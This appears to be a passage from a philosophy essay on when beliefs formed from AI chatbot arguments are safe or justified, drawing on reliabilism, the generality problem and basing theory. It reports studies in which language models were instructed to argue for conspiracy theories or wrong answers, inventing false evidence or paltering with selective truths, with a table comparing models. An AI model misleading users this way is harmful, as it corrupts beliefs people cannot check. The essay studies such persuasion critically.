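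*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the two probabilities. Its participants, psychology students, answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. In the first experiment, the last discussion was about a question the student had felt very unsure about, and the assistant always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded the student 76% of the time when its own answer was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. From a prior of 0.5, those rates give a probability of 0.48 that an answer the student was persuaded to accept is right. For the first question discussed, which the student had felt sure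 about, the rates were 84% and 57% across the first two experiments, which gives 0.60.

Both calculations assume a system equally ready to argue for either answer, as this one was. They suggest that people can distinguish true arguments from false ones somewhat when they already have firm views on the subject, and hardly at all when they don't. Unfortunately, as Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know.

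The listener could make up for this by learning what kind of persuader she has. In the first experiment, students found out the right answer after each discussion. An assistant that had been right four times then persuaded 95% of them on the last question, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, nobody told students the answers, and an assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded almost as many as one that had been right four times (89% and 90%).

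### Misleading with true statements

One possible fix is to require the persuader to tell the truth. In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Arguing against the theory worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6 points.

When the model was told to support the theory, it failed to in about 15% of conversations, which accounts for part of the drop. Often it began to lay out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. A good persuader would behave in roughly this way, changing its argument to fit the facts even when it had been told which conclusion to support.

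But when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% as large as in Study 2, even though only 5.9% of its claims were false, down from 22.8%. The researchers call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. The model could pick out suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two truths side by side so that they seemed to imply something untrue. False claims hadn't accounted for the whole effect in the earlier studies either. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2.

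An obvious objection to judging persuaders by what they would have said in other circumstances is that a good argument is good whoever offers it. On this view, if the paid system's account of the enzyme is correct, Mara has no reason to care who paid for it or what it would have told somebody else.

The objection is right for some arguments. If a chatbot tells a pupil that 91 is 7 × 13, he can check this by multiplying the numbers himself. It doesn't matter if the same chatbot would also argue that 101 isn't prime, because any factors it offered would fail the same check. Comparing the probabilities gives the same result. He would almost never accept such an argument if its conclusion were false, so his being persuaded is excellent evidence that the conclusion is true, even if the chatbot is dishonest.

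Mara can't check what happens in her small intestine, so she has to take the premises on trust. Even if they are all true, what they support depends on how the chatbot chose them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers have run 20 small trials to see whether the juice affects a new tablet. If it does, each trial has an 80% chance of finding an effect, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance of a false alarm. The chatbot accurately describes three trials, all of which found an effect.

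If the AI picked those three at random, its report is 64 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't (0.8³ divided by 0.2³), so a credence of 0.5 should rise to about 0.98. If it searched the 20 for three that found an effect, it was almost certain to find them if the effect is real, and had a 79% chance of finding them if it isn't. The credence should then rise only to about 0.56. Mara sees the same three true descriptions in both cases.

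The objector can reply that an argument that leaves out 17 trials isn't a good one. That seems fair, but then Mara can't tell whether an argument is good just by reading it. She needs to know something about how the persuader selected the evidence, which depends on its dispositions. Kokotajlo also quotes the suggestion that many people may already live in a world where taking arguments at face value is a security weakness, and that without filters they trust, they might sensibly dismiss sophisticated arguments. The drawback is that they would dismiss sound arguments too, but this policy may not be foolish for someone who can check neither the premises nor the source.

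### Influence that tracks reasons

Some philosophers define manipulation by how the influencer selects the means of influence. Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, a working draft, holds that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. An honest persuader wants you to be convinced for the right reasons, so if she notices that her argument is unsound, she will normally stop, even if you still find it convincing. A manipulator carries on, because she cares only about the argument's effect. If she gets you to do what you had good reason to do, Gorin attributes that to "normative luck".

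In one of Gorin's examples, Carlos tells his boss at a party that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. He believes it, but he wants her to like him and would have said it even if he had thought she was incompetent. Like the paid system's correct explanation, his praise is true as far as he can tell, but that isn't why he gives it. On this account, good intentions don't remove the problem. A doctor who frames the odds to steer a patient towards the best treatment cares about the patient's reasons, but she chose the framing only because it works.

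Gorin's account and the comparison of probabilities agree on the cases so far, but they disagree on one he calls "Trust Me". Somebody plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To prepare you, he spends that time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. Gorin thinks the liar is manipulating you all along, and he also thinks the case counts against the idea that manipulation must bypass or subvert the victim's reasoning. Yet if the facts had been different, the advice would have been different too, because false advice would have spoiled the plan. So your beliefs about the subjects he advised you on may be safe.

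A defender of the safety test could say that the manipulator is really trying to instill the belief that he can be trusted, and that this belief is false. I find no such easy answer for the arguments themselves if each of them is also manipulative.

The two months of groundwork would probably succeed. Jones and colleagues ended their third experiment with a question that each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded 67% of the students who had seen it be right in all four earlier discussions, and 21% of those who had seen it be wrong in all four.

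Gorin's account relies on the manipulator's motives, and it isn't clear that a chatbot has any. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, offers a version that doesn't need them. On his view, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer didn't choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the person. Indifference to revealing reasons is enough, even if nobody intends a trick. "Aim" can also mean function here. If a recommender system's function is to hold people's attention, and it shows them whatever does so, it works manipulatively even if its designers wish everyone well.

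Klenk tentatively suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A gap between the two would be a sign of manipulation. The paid system gave Mara exactly the text that an honest system would have written, so there is no gap, even though the company doesn't care at all about her reasons. One conversation therefore isn't enough for this test, and a tester would also have to ask about other tablets.

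Klenk also sees a risk that his criterion makes all generative AI manipulative, which would erase the line between proper and improper uses of it. A milder form of this worry arises with a sales chatbot that its developer has trained only to sell, and which has learned that accurate explanations sell best. Klenk's criterion counts its influence as manipulative because it is indifferent to the customers' reasons, yet the customers learn the truth. The problem seems to be that the chatbot would start to mislead them as soon as falsehoods sold better. If that could easily happen, their beliefs are unsafe and it seems fair to call the chatbot manipulative, but that label seems harsh if something like quick refunds and angry reviews reliably kept falsehoods from selling better. Indifference may therefore be better treated as a warning about a persuader's dispositions than as sufficient for manipulation.

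### Whose dispositions count

A chatbot's argument depends partly on the model, which a developer trains, and partly on standing instructions from the operator, the company or person who runs the service. Changing either can greatly change how the chatbot persuades and what effect it has. In a fourth study, with 1,272 participants, Costello and colleagues repeated the experiment with four newer models, again allowing them to invent evidence. The table compares these results with the earlier ones for chatbots instructed to argue for the theory.

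| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | Supporting claims rated false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retrained not to refuse | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

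GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and people came away believing them less. So a developer can build a model whose arguments depend on the facts even when the operator's instructions don't. The other three newer models did more or less what the operator wanted. Refusals also vary with the request and the version. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that, in an earlier round of tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15–20% of requests to persuade people of conspiracy theories or of undermining human control. Earlier models had refused almost none, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly everything. All of these companies have since released newer models, so the figures don't describe their current products.

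The safety of Mara's belief depends on both the operator's instructions and how the model responds to them, because she reads only the final output. An unscrupulous operator doesn't harm her if the model refuses to mislead her, nor does an obedient model if its operator has told it to be accurate. If she is misled, responsibility depends on whether the operator ordered the false argument or the model made a mistake, but she may not be able to tell which happened. The students whose assistant had been wrong four times in a row, on orders, thought it about as likely that the assistant was mistaken as that somebody had told it to mislead them.

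Safety also depends on how close the world is in which the operator asked for the opposite. In the conspiracy experiments that world was as close as possible, because a random draw decided which instructions each chatbot got. If a pharmacy chain runs Mara's chatbot, that world is remote, because nobody at the company has ever thought of telling it to recommend grapefruit juice with felodipine. The model would have obeyed such an order, but that alone doesn't make her belief unsafe. Otherwise nobody could learn anything from an obedient model, or from a conscientious press officer who would have read out a different statement if her employer had written one.

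But a belief isn't safe just because the AI couldn't easily have been given the opposite instructions. The breakfast-drink company would never tell its chatbot to praise grapefruit juice, because it would give the same instructions whatever tablet Mara took. The pharmacy chain's instructions are equally stable, but they tell the chatbot to give accurate answers, so what it argues depends on the tablet. It is better to ask whether the chatbot would have argued differently if its conclusion had been false. A change of instructions matters only if it could easily have happened and would have left Mara with a false belief.

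An AI that tells someone the truth could sometimes easily have told them something false. Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends whichever vacuum cleaner has the highest profit margin that week. On Friday it tells a customer that the blue one is the most reliable, which is true. On Monday it would have told her the same about the red one. Her belief is unsafe even though the chatbot told her the truth and would have kept doing so through Sunday.

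It is harder to decide whether to count competing services. Mara might easily have opened a different app whose operator had worse motives. If her method was asking the pharmacy's chatbot, what the other app would have argued is irrelevant. If her method was asking whichever chatbot was handy, she is in the same position as Tom with his box of thermometers, and her belief looks unsafe even though nothing was wrong with the system she used.

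## Which method counts: the generality problem for AI outputs

What Mara did can be accurately described both as "asking the pharmacy's chatbot" and as "asking whichever chatbot was handy." The verdict on her belief depends on which description identifies her method, and the generality problem is the difficulty of choosing between them.

The best-known statement of the problem is Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), an attack on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. In their example Smith, who knows her trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple nearby. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and what Smith did belongs to endlessly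 many types. She formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also judged the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane, and judgments of that type are usually unreliable. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory doesn't settle whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman think a solution has to follow from a general principle and give believable verdicts. It also can't assume the evaluation it is supposed to explain, for instance by recognising only two types, belief on adequate evidence and belief on inadequate evidence. Picking the type case by case to match what we already think about the belief is like explaining the result of a horse race by saying that the suitable type of horse won. They concluded that the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak".

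### Three accuracy figures for one belief

Suppose the chatbot in the sound-argument version looked up the felodipine label and quoted its warning about grapefruit juice. At least three descriptions then fit what Mara did. The accuracy figures below are invented, and so is the rule that a method must be right at least 90% of the time.

| What Mara did | Invented accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
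| Asked a chatbot | 95% | Pass |
| Asked this model version about drug interactions | 70% | Fail |
| Read an answer quoted from a drug label | 99% | Pass |

These figures don't conflict. Chatbots in general may do better than 70% because people mostly ask them easier things. If this model version answers 1,000 questions about interactions, it might quote a label for 300 of them and get 297 right, then answer the other 700 without looking anything up and get 403 right. Its overall accuracy would be 70%, but it would be 99% for the answers that quote a label and about 58% for the rest.

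Williamson doesn't treat safety as a matter of probability, but the verdict on safety can change in the same way. If Mara's method was reading a quoted label, the worlds in which the chatbot answered without looking anything up don't count, and her belief is probably safe. If her method was asking this model version about drug interactions, those worlds count, and her belief is unsafe if the search could easily have failed and left her with a wrong answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson accepts that safety faces the generality problem too.

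It is also unclear where the method begins. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, compares forming a belief to travelling from Michigan to a friend's flat in New York. The traveller may be good at walking from the subway but bad at getting to the airport on time, and the same last step completes both the walk and the whole journey. Mara's reading of the label starts when the quotation appears on her screen, but a longer process starts with the chatbot's search, which might have fetched the wrong drug's label. The 99% therefore means little unless the measurement included failed searches.

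### Why AI outputs are a hard case

Newspapers raise the same problem. In Weatherson's example, someone learns from *The Onion* that Barack Obama is president. The method is reliable if it is described as believing what a newspaper prints, but not if it is described as believing what *The Onion* prints, because *The Onion* is satirical. That reader can find out what kind of paper it is, whereas chatbot users often can't see the facts that matter most about the chatbot.

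A developer can replace the model behind an app without changing the app's name or telling anyone. "Asking this app" then covers several systems, and an accuracy figure from the spring may describe a model that nobody can use by autumn. Users usually can't see the operator's standing instructions, or system prompt, either. These instructions can matter a great deal, as Costello and colleagues found when they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Even "asking this model version" may therefore be too broad a description of the method.

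Accuracy can also vary sharply with topic and phrasing. A pharmacist who knows the rare drug interactions almost certainly knows the common ones, but that inference is shakier for a language model. A model that does well when Mara names her tablet may do badly when she calls it "my blood pressure pill". The model's answer can also depend on random sampling. If the description of the method includes the exact random draw, the accuracy on her question is either 100% or 0%. If the description leaves the draw out, it may cover answers that contradict each other.

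### Methods the user cannot tell apart

Robert Nozick held that two methods differ only if the believer can detect the difference. Williamson rejects this and distinguishes methods, which he calls bases, very finely. In one of his examples, somebody looks at two people's wedding rings and concludes that they are married. If only one of the two reliably wears the ring, looking at that person's ring is a different method from looking at the other's, even if the observer doesn't know which person that is.

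His reason is that conditions can change too gradually to notice. Someone looking at a pencil on a desk walks slowly backwards until it is a blur and she is only guessing. She can't tell at which step her eyesight stopped being reliable. If looking from close up and from far away were the same method, her later errors would imply that she didn't know there was a pencil even when she was standing over it.

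The implications for Mara are inferences, because Williamson was not writing about chatbots, and neither were Comesaña or Lyons, whose proposals come next. On Williamson's view, asking a sound model on Monday and asking its faulty replacement on Tuesday would be different methods, even if the screens look alike. Mara could know on Monday and fail to know on Tuesday without noticing any change. This seems to describe her position correctly, but it hardly helps her decide what to believe.

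An auditor can do more with a fine description of the method, by testing each combination of model, instructions and search tools separately instead of assuming that a result carries over. The developer would have to keep records of which combination answered which user. But a developer could also use fine descriptions to excuse almost anything. For example, "asking the chatbot when it has read the label correctly" is a method with hardly any errors. Williamson doesn't offer safety as an independent test and has no rule against such a description, but an auditor needs a description that doesn't depend on already knowing the verdict.

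### Naming the method by the evidence

Comesaña, in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, proposes that the relevant type is always "believing that *p* based on *e*", where *p* is the claim and *e* is the evidence the person bases her belief on. If *e* includes other beliefs, she must be justified in holding those too. One way to define reliability is then to require that the objective probability of *p* given *e*, not the believer's own estimate of it, be above some threshold.

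This gives a single answer in each case and separates some of Mara's versions. In the flattery version, *e* is the compliment, and in the sound-argument version, it is the explanation. But *e* consists of the person's own mental states, such as experiences and beliefs, so it doesn't include who paid for the chatbot. If an honest system and a paid one show her the same words, and she has the same background beliefs, her method is the same.

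Conee and Feldman give an example against describing methods by their inputs and outputs. Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Only elm leaves have exactly those notches, so a method that goes from seeing such a leaf to believing that the tree is an elm would never go wrong, even though Jones's reasoning is nonsense. Comesaña can answer that Jones also relies on an unjustified belief about magic numbers.

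Stable facts cause the same trouble here as they did for safety. If *p* is "felodipine and grapefruit juice don't mix", even a coin toss seems to count as a reliable way of reaching it. If *p* is "my tablet and grapefruit juice don't mix", Mara could have been wrong, because she might have been taking a different tablet. Choosing how to word her belief therefore raises the same problem as choosing how to describe her method.

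Even so, Comesaña's proposal suggests that Mara would do well to ask exactly what evidence she is relying on. A bare "no" is different evidence from a quotation that she can compare with the leaflet. An auditor could group test answers by what the user sees. With the invented figures, answers that quote a label would score 99% and the rest about 58%, which is more informative than the overall 70%. Even without improving the model, a developer could help users by showing which answers came from a label, but would harm them by making the other answers look as if they did too.

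### Algorithms and parameters

Jones's notches and magic numbers are a problem because the route from evidence to belief seems to matter. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, treats that route as part of the method. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. Looking up the answer in a table, adding repeatedly and using the method children learn at school are three different algorithms for multiplying two numbers, even though they give the same products. Parameters are psychological variables, such as attention, mood or the contrast of an image on the retina, that affect the processing in a lawlike way. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if the algorithms and the parameter values are the same. The day of the week doesn't affect the type, because it isn't a variable in any psychological law.

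Lyons's uncle watches Fox News and comes to believe that immigrants are planning to destroy America. His process combines hearing, understanding and accepting what somebody says, and is not simply "watching television" or "watching Fox News". His affection for the channel is a parameter of the process if it makes him readier to accept what he hears. This account fits the flattery version of Mara's case well, because Lyons notes that a good mood can push people towards quick, effortless thinking, and Mara is pleased and skips the explanation. On this view, a user should watch for the conditions that make her less careful.

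The chatbot mostly falls outside the theory. Who paid for it is a fact about Mara's environment, and Lyons deliberately leaves open where an environment's boundaries lie. He mentions that a process might span more than one person. If it could also span a person and a machine, one might treat the model and its search tool as part of the algorithm, and the system prompt and the amount of randomness as parameters. Auditors and developers would then have a workable rule that any change that systematically affects the answers creates a new method and needs a new test. But this extends Lyons's theory, and it would need laws about how language models behave in place of psychological laws.

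Cases of uneven accuracy show both the view's appeal and its awkwardness. Lyons imagines someone who identifies birds by a single algorithm and, without knowing it, is much more accurate with some species than with others. He accepts that, in at least some such cases, all her bird beliefs are equally justified. In support, he describes someone who "multiplies" by adding, and so gets 2 × 2 right but deserves no credit for it. By the same reasoning, the chatbot that always answers "no" deserves no credit when "no" is correct.

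If a model is excellent on common drugs and poor on new ones, a patient prescribed a new drug shouldn't rely on its average score. Lyons thinks lasting differences in reliability usually reflect differences in parameters. A birdwatcher, for example, might use seven features to recognise a blue jay and only two for a crow. A developer could look for a similar difference in a model, such as whether it found a relevant document before answering. Until somebody finds the cause, an auditor should report scores by topic, even if topics aren't methods in Lyons's sense.

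### Letting the purpose decide

Mark Heller argued in 1995 that there is no single correct level of generality, because what counts as "reliable" depends on the speaker's context. Conee and Feldman grant that this sometimes works. Suppose a man says he has tried starting his old car by rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key, and that only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which type of process he means. But they object that most remarks about what someone knows come with no such list. The speaker may also have the wrong process in mind. For example, Jones might deny that Smith knows what bird she identified, thinking she relied on a brief glimpse in poor light, when in fact she recognised its song.

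The objection about missing lists is much weaker for audits, because an auditor can write down the question first. If the question is whether an app should give advice about medicines, 95% accuracy across all topics is irrelevant. A developer deciding whether to release an update would compare the old and new versions on the same questions. Mara, deciding about breakfast, needs a description she can recognise from what she can see, such as "an answer about a medicine, from this app, with the label quoted". The birdsong objection still applies. If an auditor tests the model with its search tool off, but Mara's app has it on, the auditor has measured a process she didn't use.

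We also have to distinguish purpose from convenience. *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* (Bishop, 2009) describes Paula, who does thousands of simple sums between noon and 4:55 and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends the optimism by pointing out that her beliefs from noon to five are overwhelmingly true. A company does something similar when it answers questions about its chatbot's medical advice by quoting the chatbot's overall accuracy.

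Despite this risk, letting the purpose decide seems the most useful of the four answers for judging influence, provided that the auditor chooses the description before seeing the results and includes in it whatever is known to affect the answers. The drawback is that the verdict on whether Mara's belief is safe may vary with the purpose.

### Whether every theory has the problem

Bishop argues that giving up on reliability and safety wouldn't avoid the generality problem. In his main case, a doctor, Sandra, has to judge whether Sam, a heart attack patient, is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a simple decision tree that she knows is more reliable than doctors' own judgement. According to the tree, Sam is at high risk if his systolic blood pressure fell to 91 or below in the first 24 hours, or if he is over 62.5 and has sinus tachycardia (a rapid heartbeat). Otherwise he is at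 low risk. Sandra applies the tree and believes that Sam is at low risk.

Sandra seems to be justified because she knows that the tree is reliable and that she used it. But what she did also belongs to many unreliable types, so any theory that accepts this justification must explain why the tree is the type that counts. Her choice to rely on the tree can't be the whole explanation, because Paula could choose her noon-to-five type too. We also can't always appeal to the person's other evidence. For example, in Bishop's second case, someone who knows almost nothing about Lincoln defers to a proven expert on American history.

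Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that these examples create no such problem for some theories of justification. Even if he is right, Bishop's cases are close to Mara's. If she trusts a chatbot because it scored well on a published test, she still needs some reason to think the test measured the kind of answer she got.

### Reliable algorithms and the position to know

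The same dispute has reached machine learning. One way to justify trust in an algorithm is transparency, which means showing how its internal functions and variables compute the output. Durán, in *Beyond Transparency*, defends an alternative called computational reliabilism, on which the justification doesn't depend on what anyone can show about the algorithm's internal workings. As Vandenburgh (2023) summarizes the view in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, the justification depends on how reliable the algorithm is in actual use. The evidence for that can include a history of successful use, tests of robustness and the support of experts. This view is attractive for chatbots, since Mara can't inspect the model and would learn little if she could.

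A history of use is good evidence of reliability only if somebody has checked the answers independently. Weatherson discusses a person who reads a device, believes what it displays and concludes that it was accurate on that occasion. Each step looks reasonable, but she has used the device's own reading to judge its accuracy. Similarly, the fact that users accepted a thousand of an AI's answers does not show that those answers were correct.

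Vandenburgh objects that reliability isn't enough even when the record is sound. He argues that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He describes a model that detects Covid from chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images came from different collections, and the model learned to use incidental differences between them, such as the space above patients' shoulders. It might still be right most of the time. Similarly, a model that never detects a disease found in 2% of patients would be right 98% of the time. Vandenburgh compares such models to a court that blames the Blue Bus company for a crash only because it runs 80% of the city's buses.

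He uses safety to make the complaint precise. Researchers made X-ray images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the Covid model did worse on them. Naming a different tablet in Mara's question is the same kind of test. Looking inside the model gives weaker evidence. In Vandenburgh's toy example, a model has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*, where *y* is an irrelevant 0 or 1, and answers "1" if *z* is above 0.5. An analysis of the model would show that *y* influences *z*, yet the answer is right whatever *y* is.

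His condition doesn't remove the generality problem, though. Suppose a Covid detector mistakes SARS for Covid. Vandenburgh says its correct diagnoses can support safe beliefs where SARS is very rare but not in a hospital where it is fairly common. The model is the same in both places, so the right description of the method has to include the setting, and it isn't obvious whether that means the ward, the hospital or the city.

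The step from knowledge to trust is also disputable, because Vandenburgh relies on the principle that people should believe only what they know. A reliabilist can reject this principle because it would count Mara's belief as improper when an honest source repeats an undetectable misprint. The condition seems more reasonable as a standard for a developer who invites patients to act on answers without checking them. A person may also be in a position to know something without being able to tell that they are. If Williamson is right about methods, Mara could meet the condition while a neighbour who asked the same app the same question and got the same answer did not, because the developer had moved the neighbour to a worse model that morning.

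## The basing condition: believing for the reasons the AI gave

Suppose the developer's models never fail, and the developer replaces the conversation with a small implant in Mara's head. When she reaches for the grapefruit juice, the system looks up her tablet and the implant makes her believe the right answer. She gets no explanation and doesn't know where the thought comes from. Because she takes felodipine, she finds herself sure that the juice is a problem. If she took a tablet that the juice doesn't affect, she would be sure that the juice was fine.

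Her belief is both safe and sensitive. The system also does perfectly on the comparison of probabilities for persuaders, since it convinces her of a claim whenever the claim is true and never when it is false. Yet this hardly seems a proper way to change somebody's mind, because she has no reason of her own for holding the belief.

### Reliable beliefs without reasons

The implant is an AI version of a thought experiment that Keith Lehrer published in 1990 and that Sylvan reproduces in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*. A surgeon puts a tiny device into the head of a man called Mr Truetemp. The device measures the air temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He doesn't know why he thinks about the temperature so much, never checks a thermometer, and accepts the thoughts without reflection. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature, and many philosophers deny that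 his beliefs are even justified. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, however, argues that the case is underdescribed, which leads readers to make mistaken assumptions about Truetemp's situation.

Pritchard describes a similar case in which a man called Temp relies on a broken thermometer whose readings fluctuate at random. A helper hidden in the room watches the thermometer and adjusts the heating to match each reading. Mara's case would be similar if a chatbot answered her at random and the pharmacy quietly swapped her tablets to match. In *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2020) accepts that such beliefs are bound to be true and therefore safe, but he denies that they are knowledge, because their truth has nothing to do with the believer's abilities. He had earlier tried to analyse knowledge by safety alone, as Carter recounts in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck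 Virtue Epistemology*. He later added an ability condition, which requires that the person's cognitive abilities explain her success to a significant degree.

Carter thinks knowledge also requires autonomy. Tweedt's review of Carter's 2022 book, also titled *Autonomous knowledge*, explains that the knowledge must come about through the subject and not because an external device compelled it. Carter's main argument changes Truetemp's device so that it also makes Truetemp believe a good reason for each temperature belief and hold the belief for that reason. Mara's implant could do the same by installing the full explanation of the enzyme with the answer. She would then believe the answer for a reason, but only because the device made her do so.

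On Carter's definition, a belief lacks autonomy if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or preempted her cognitive competences, and as a result she can't get rid of it easily enough. A belief can become autonomous later. In one variation, Truetemp is free to drop his belief, examines the device, finds that it is reliable and decides to keep the belief.

Sylvan doubts that knowledge needs a separate autonomy condition. On some theories, a belief is properly based on reasons only if holding it manifests the person's competence at responding to reasons. If the implant forces the step from reason to belief, she isn't exercising that competence, so the belief isn't properly based. Sylvan and Carter therefore agree about the implant but disagree about which condition it violates. They also agree that supplying a good reason isn't enough if the system forces the conclusion, which is the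 important point for judging AI influence.

Carter and Sylvan disagree more sharply about another of Carter's cases. One woman believes that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro because she read it in a book. Scientists brainwash a second woman until her psychology matches the first woman's exactly. Carter holds that the second woman's belief isn't autonomous. Sylvan replies that if the two minds are the same, her belief manifests her rational capacities too, and she may well know who Tiro was. Even if she does know, the scientists were wrong to brainwash her. A test of influence therefore has to cover how the belief was formed as well as what supports it now.

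### Spilled tea and idle arguments

The usual view of basing is that a person believes something for a reason if the reason causes the belief. But some causes are of the wrong kind. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for that belief. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

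A good argument can also cause a belief deviantly. Suppose the chatbot's account of what happens in the small intestine makes Mara feel slightly sick, and the sickness convinces her that grapefruit juice is bad for her. The explanation causes and supports her belief, but she doesn't hold the belief for the reason the explanation gives.

Lehrer's 1971 case of the superstitious lawyer raises the opposite problem, because the lawyer has a good reason that doesn't cause his belief. Everybody thinks his client committed eight grisly murders, and the evidence points to the client's guilt in seven. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes the client is innocent of the eighth because the cards say so. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent of that murder. He understands the argument, but feelings about the case are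 so strong that it could never have convinced him without the cards. Lehrer thinks the argument can still give him knowledge, and if so, a belief can be based on a reason that doesn't cause it.

Many philosophers find it obvious that the lawyer doesn't know. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, discusses one of Robert Audi's objections, that the lawyer would have believed something false if the cards had indicated it. Korcz answers that we can suppose the cards are completely reliable and that the lawyer knows this. That removes Audi's worry, which was about safety, but it doesn't show that the argument is among the lawyer's reasons.

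Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, defend Lehrer with a simpler case. Brain scientists have made it impossible for a lawyer's evidence to affect what she believes about her client. She still reasons through the evidence carefully, sees that it shows he is innocent, and would let it affect her belief if she could. Bondy and Carter argue that she draws a normal inference from the evidence, that this is enough for basing, and that her belief is plausibly justified. They don't argue that the lawyer in Lehrer's case has knowledge, because he could easily have drawn a different card.

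Suppose Mara believes the chatbot because she likes it, then reads its explanation and follows every step. The explanation has no effect on her belief, which she would drop as soon as she stopped liking the chatbot. If Bondy and Carter are right, she may now be justified. But the chatbot's influence should be judged by what changed her mind, which was her liking for it, not the explanation. The causal view therefore seems better suited to judging influence, even if Bondy and Carter's view is better for judging her belief.

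### Other theories of basing

Marshall Swain tried to keep the causal view while agreeing with Lehrer about what the lawyer's belief is based on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Swain counts a reason as a basis if it causes the belief, or if it would have caused it had the actual causes been missing and the person still had both the belief and the reason. If the lawyer still believed in his client's innocence without the cards, public horror could not have been blocking the argument, so the argument would have caused his belief.

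In Joseph Tolliver's counterexample, a student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period from that. If she had kept both beliefs without the measurement, her belief about the period would have led her to the one about the length. Swain's theory therefore seems to imply that she bases her belief about the length on her belief about the period, which is backwards. Turri's *Believing For a Reason* adds a baseball example in which Curt Schilling pitches and his team wins. Pedro Martinez would have pitched and won if Schilling hadn't, but he sat in the clubhouse and made no difference. Similarly, if a compliment persuaded Mara first, an explanation that would otherwise have persuaded her played no part.

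Doxastic theories say that a belief is based on a reason if the person believes that the reason is a good one for holding it. This condition is too easy to meet. In one counterexample, a cult leader convinces a follower that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It would be odd to conclude that the follower's belief that it is raining is now based on his belief in God. Turri describes a job-seeker, Martin, who recognises two good reasons for thinking there is life elsewhere in the universe but is so exhausted that only one of them affects what he believes. Mara could likewise sincerely say that the explanation was a good reason, even if only the compliment caused her belief.

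Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* combines the two approaches. A belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it. Ye compares this to a computer mouse, whose button can move the cursor only because engineers built the computer in a certain way. Similarly, the belief about support explains why the reason can cause the belief. The man with the scalded leg doesn't think that seeing Sylvia is evidence of pain, and Mara, feeling sick, doesn't treat the explanation as evidence either.

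Ye holds that a belief is properly based on evidence only if the believer is also justified in thinking that the evidence supports it. In one example, a detective believes John is a murderer because of fingerprints and witnesses that strongly suggest it, but his only reason for thinking that they support this conclusion is a reading of tea leaves. His belief is improperly based, even though the evidence is good and he believes because of it. One objection is that young children have reasons for their beliefs without having views about evidence. Ye replies that a child doesn't need the vocabulary of evidence, and that a simple awareness that one thing makes another likely may be enough.

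Turri looks instead to a person's dispositions. On his account, you believe something for a reason if the way the reason causes your belief manifests your cognitive traits, which are habits of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances. These traits include taking experience at face value, reasoning in familiar patterns and trusting what others say. A glass manifests its fragility when it shatters on the floor. If someone catches a carafe because it is fragile, its fragility helps explain why it stays whole, but staying whole doesn't manifest fragility. The man who saw Sylvia has no habit of inferring pain from her presence.

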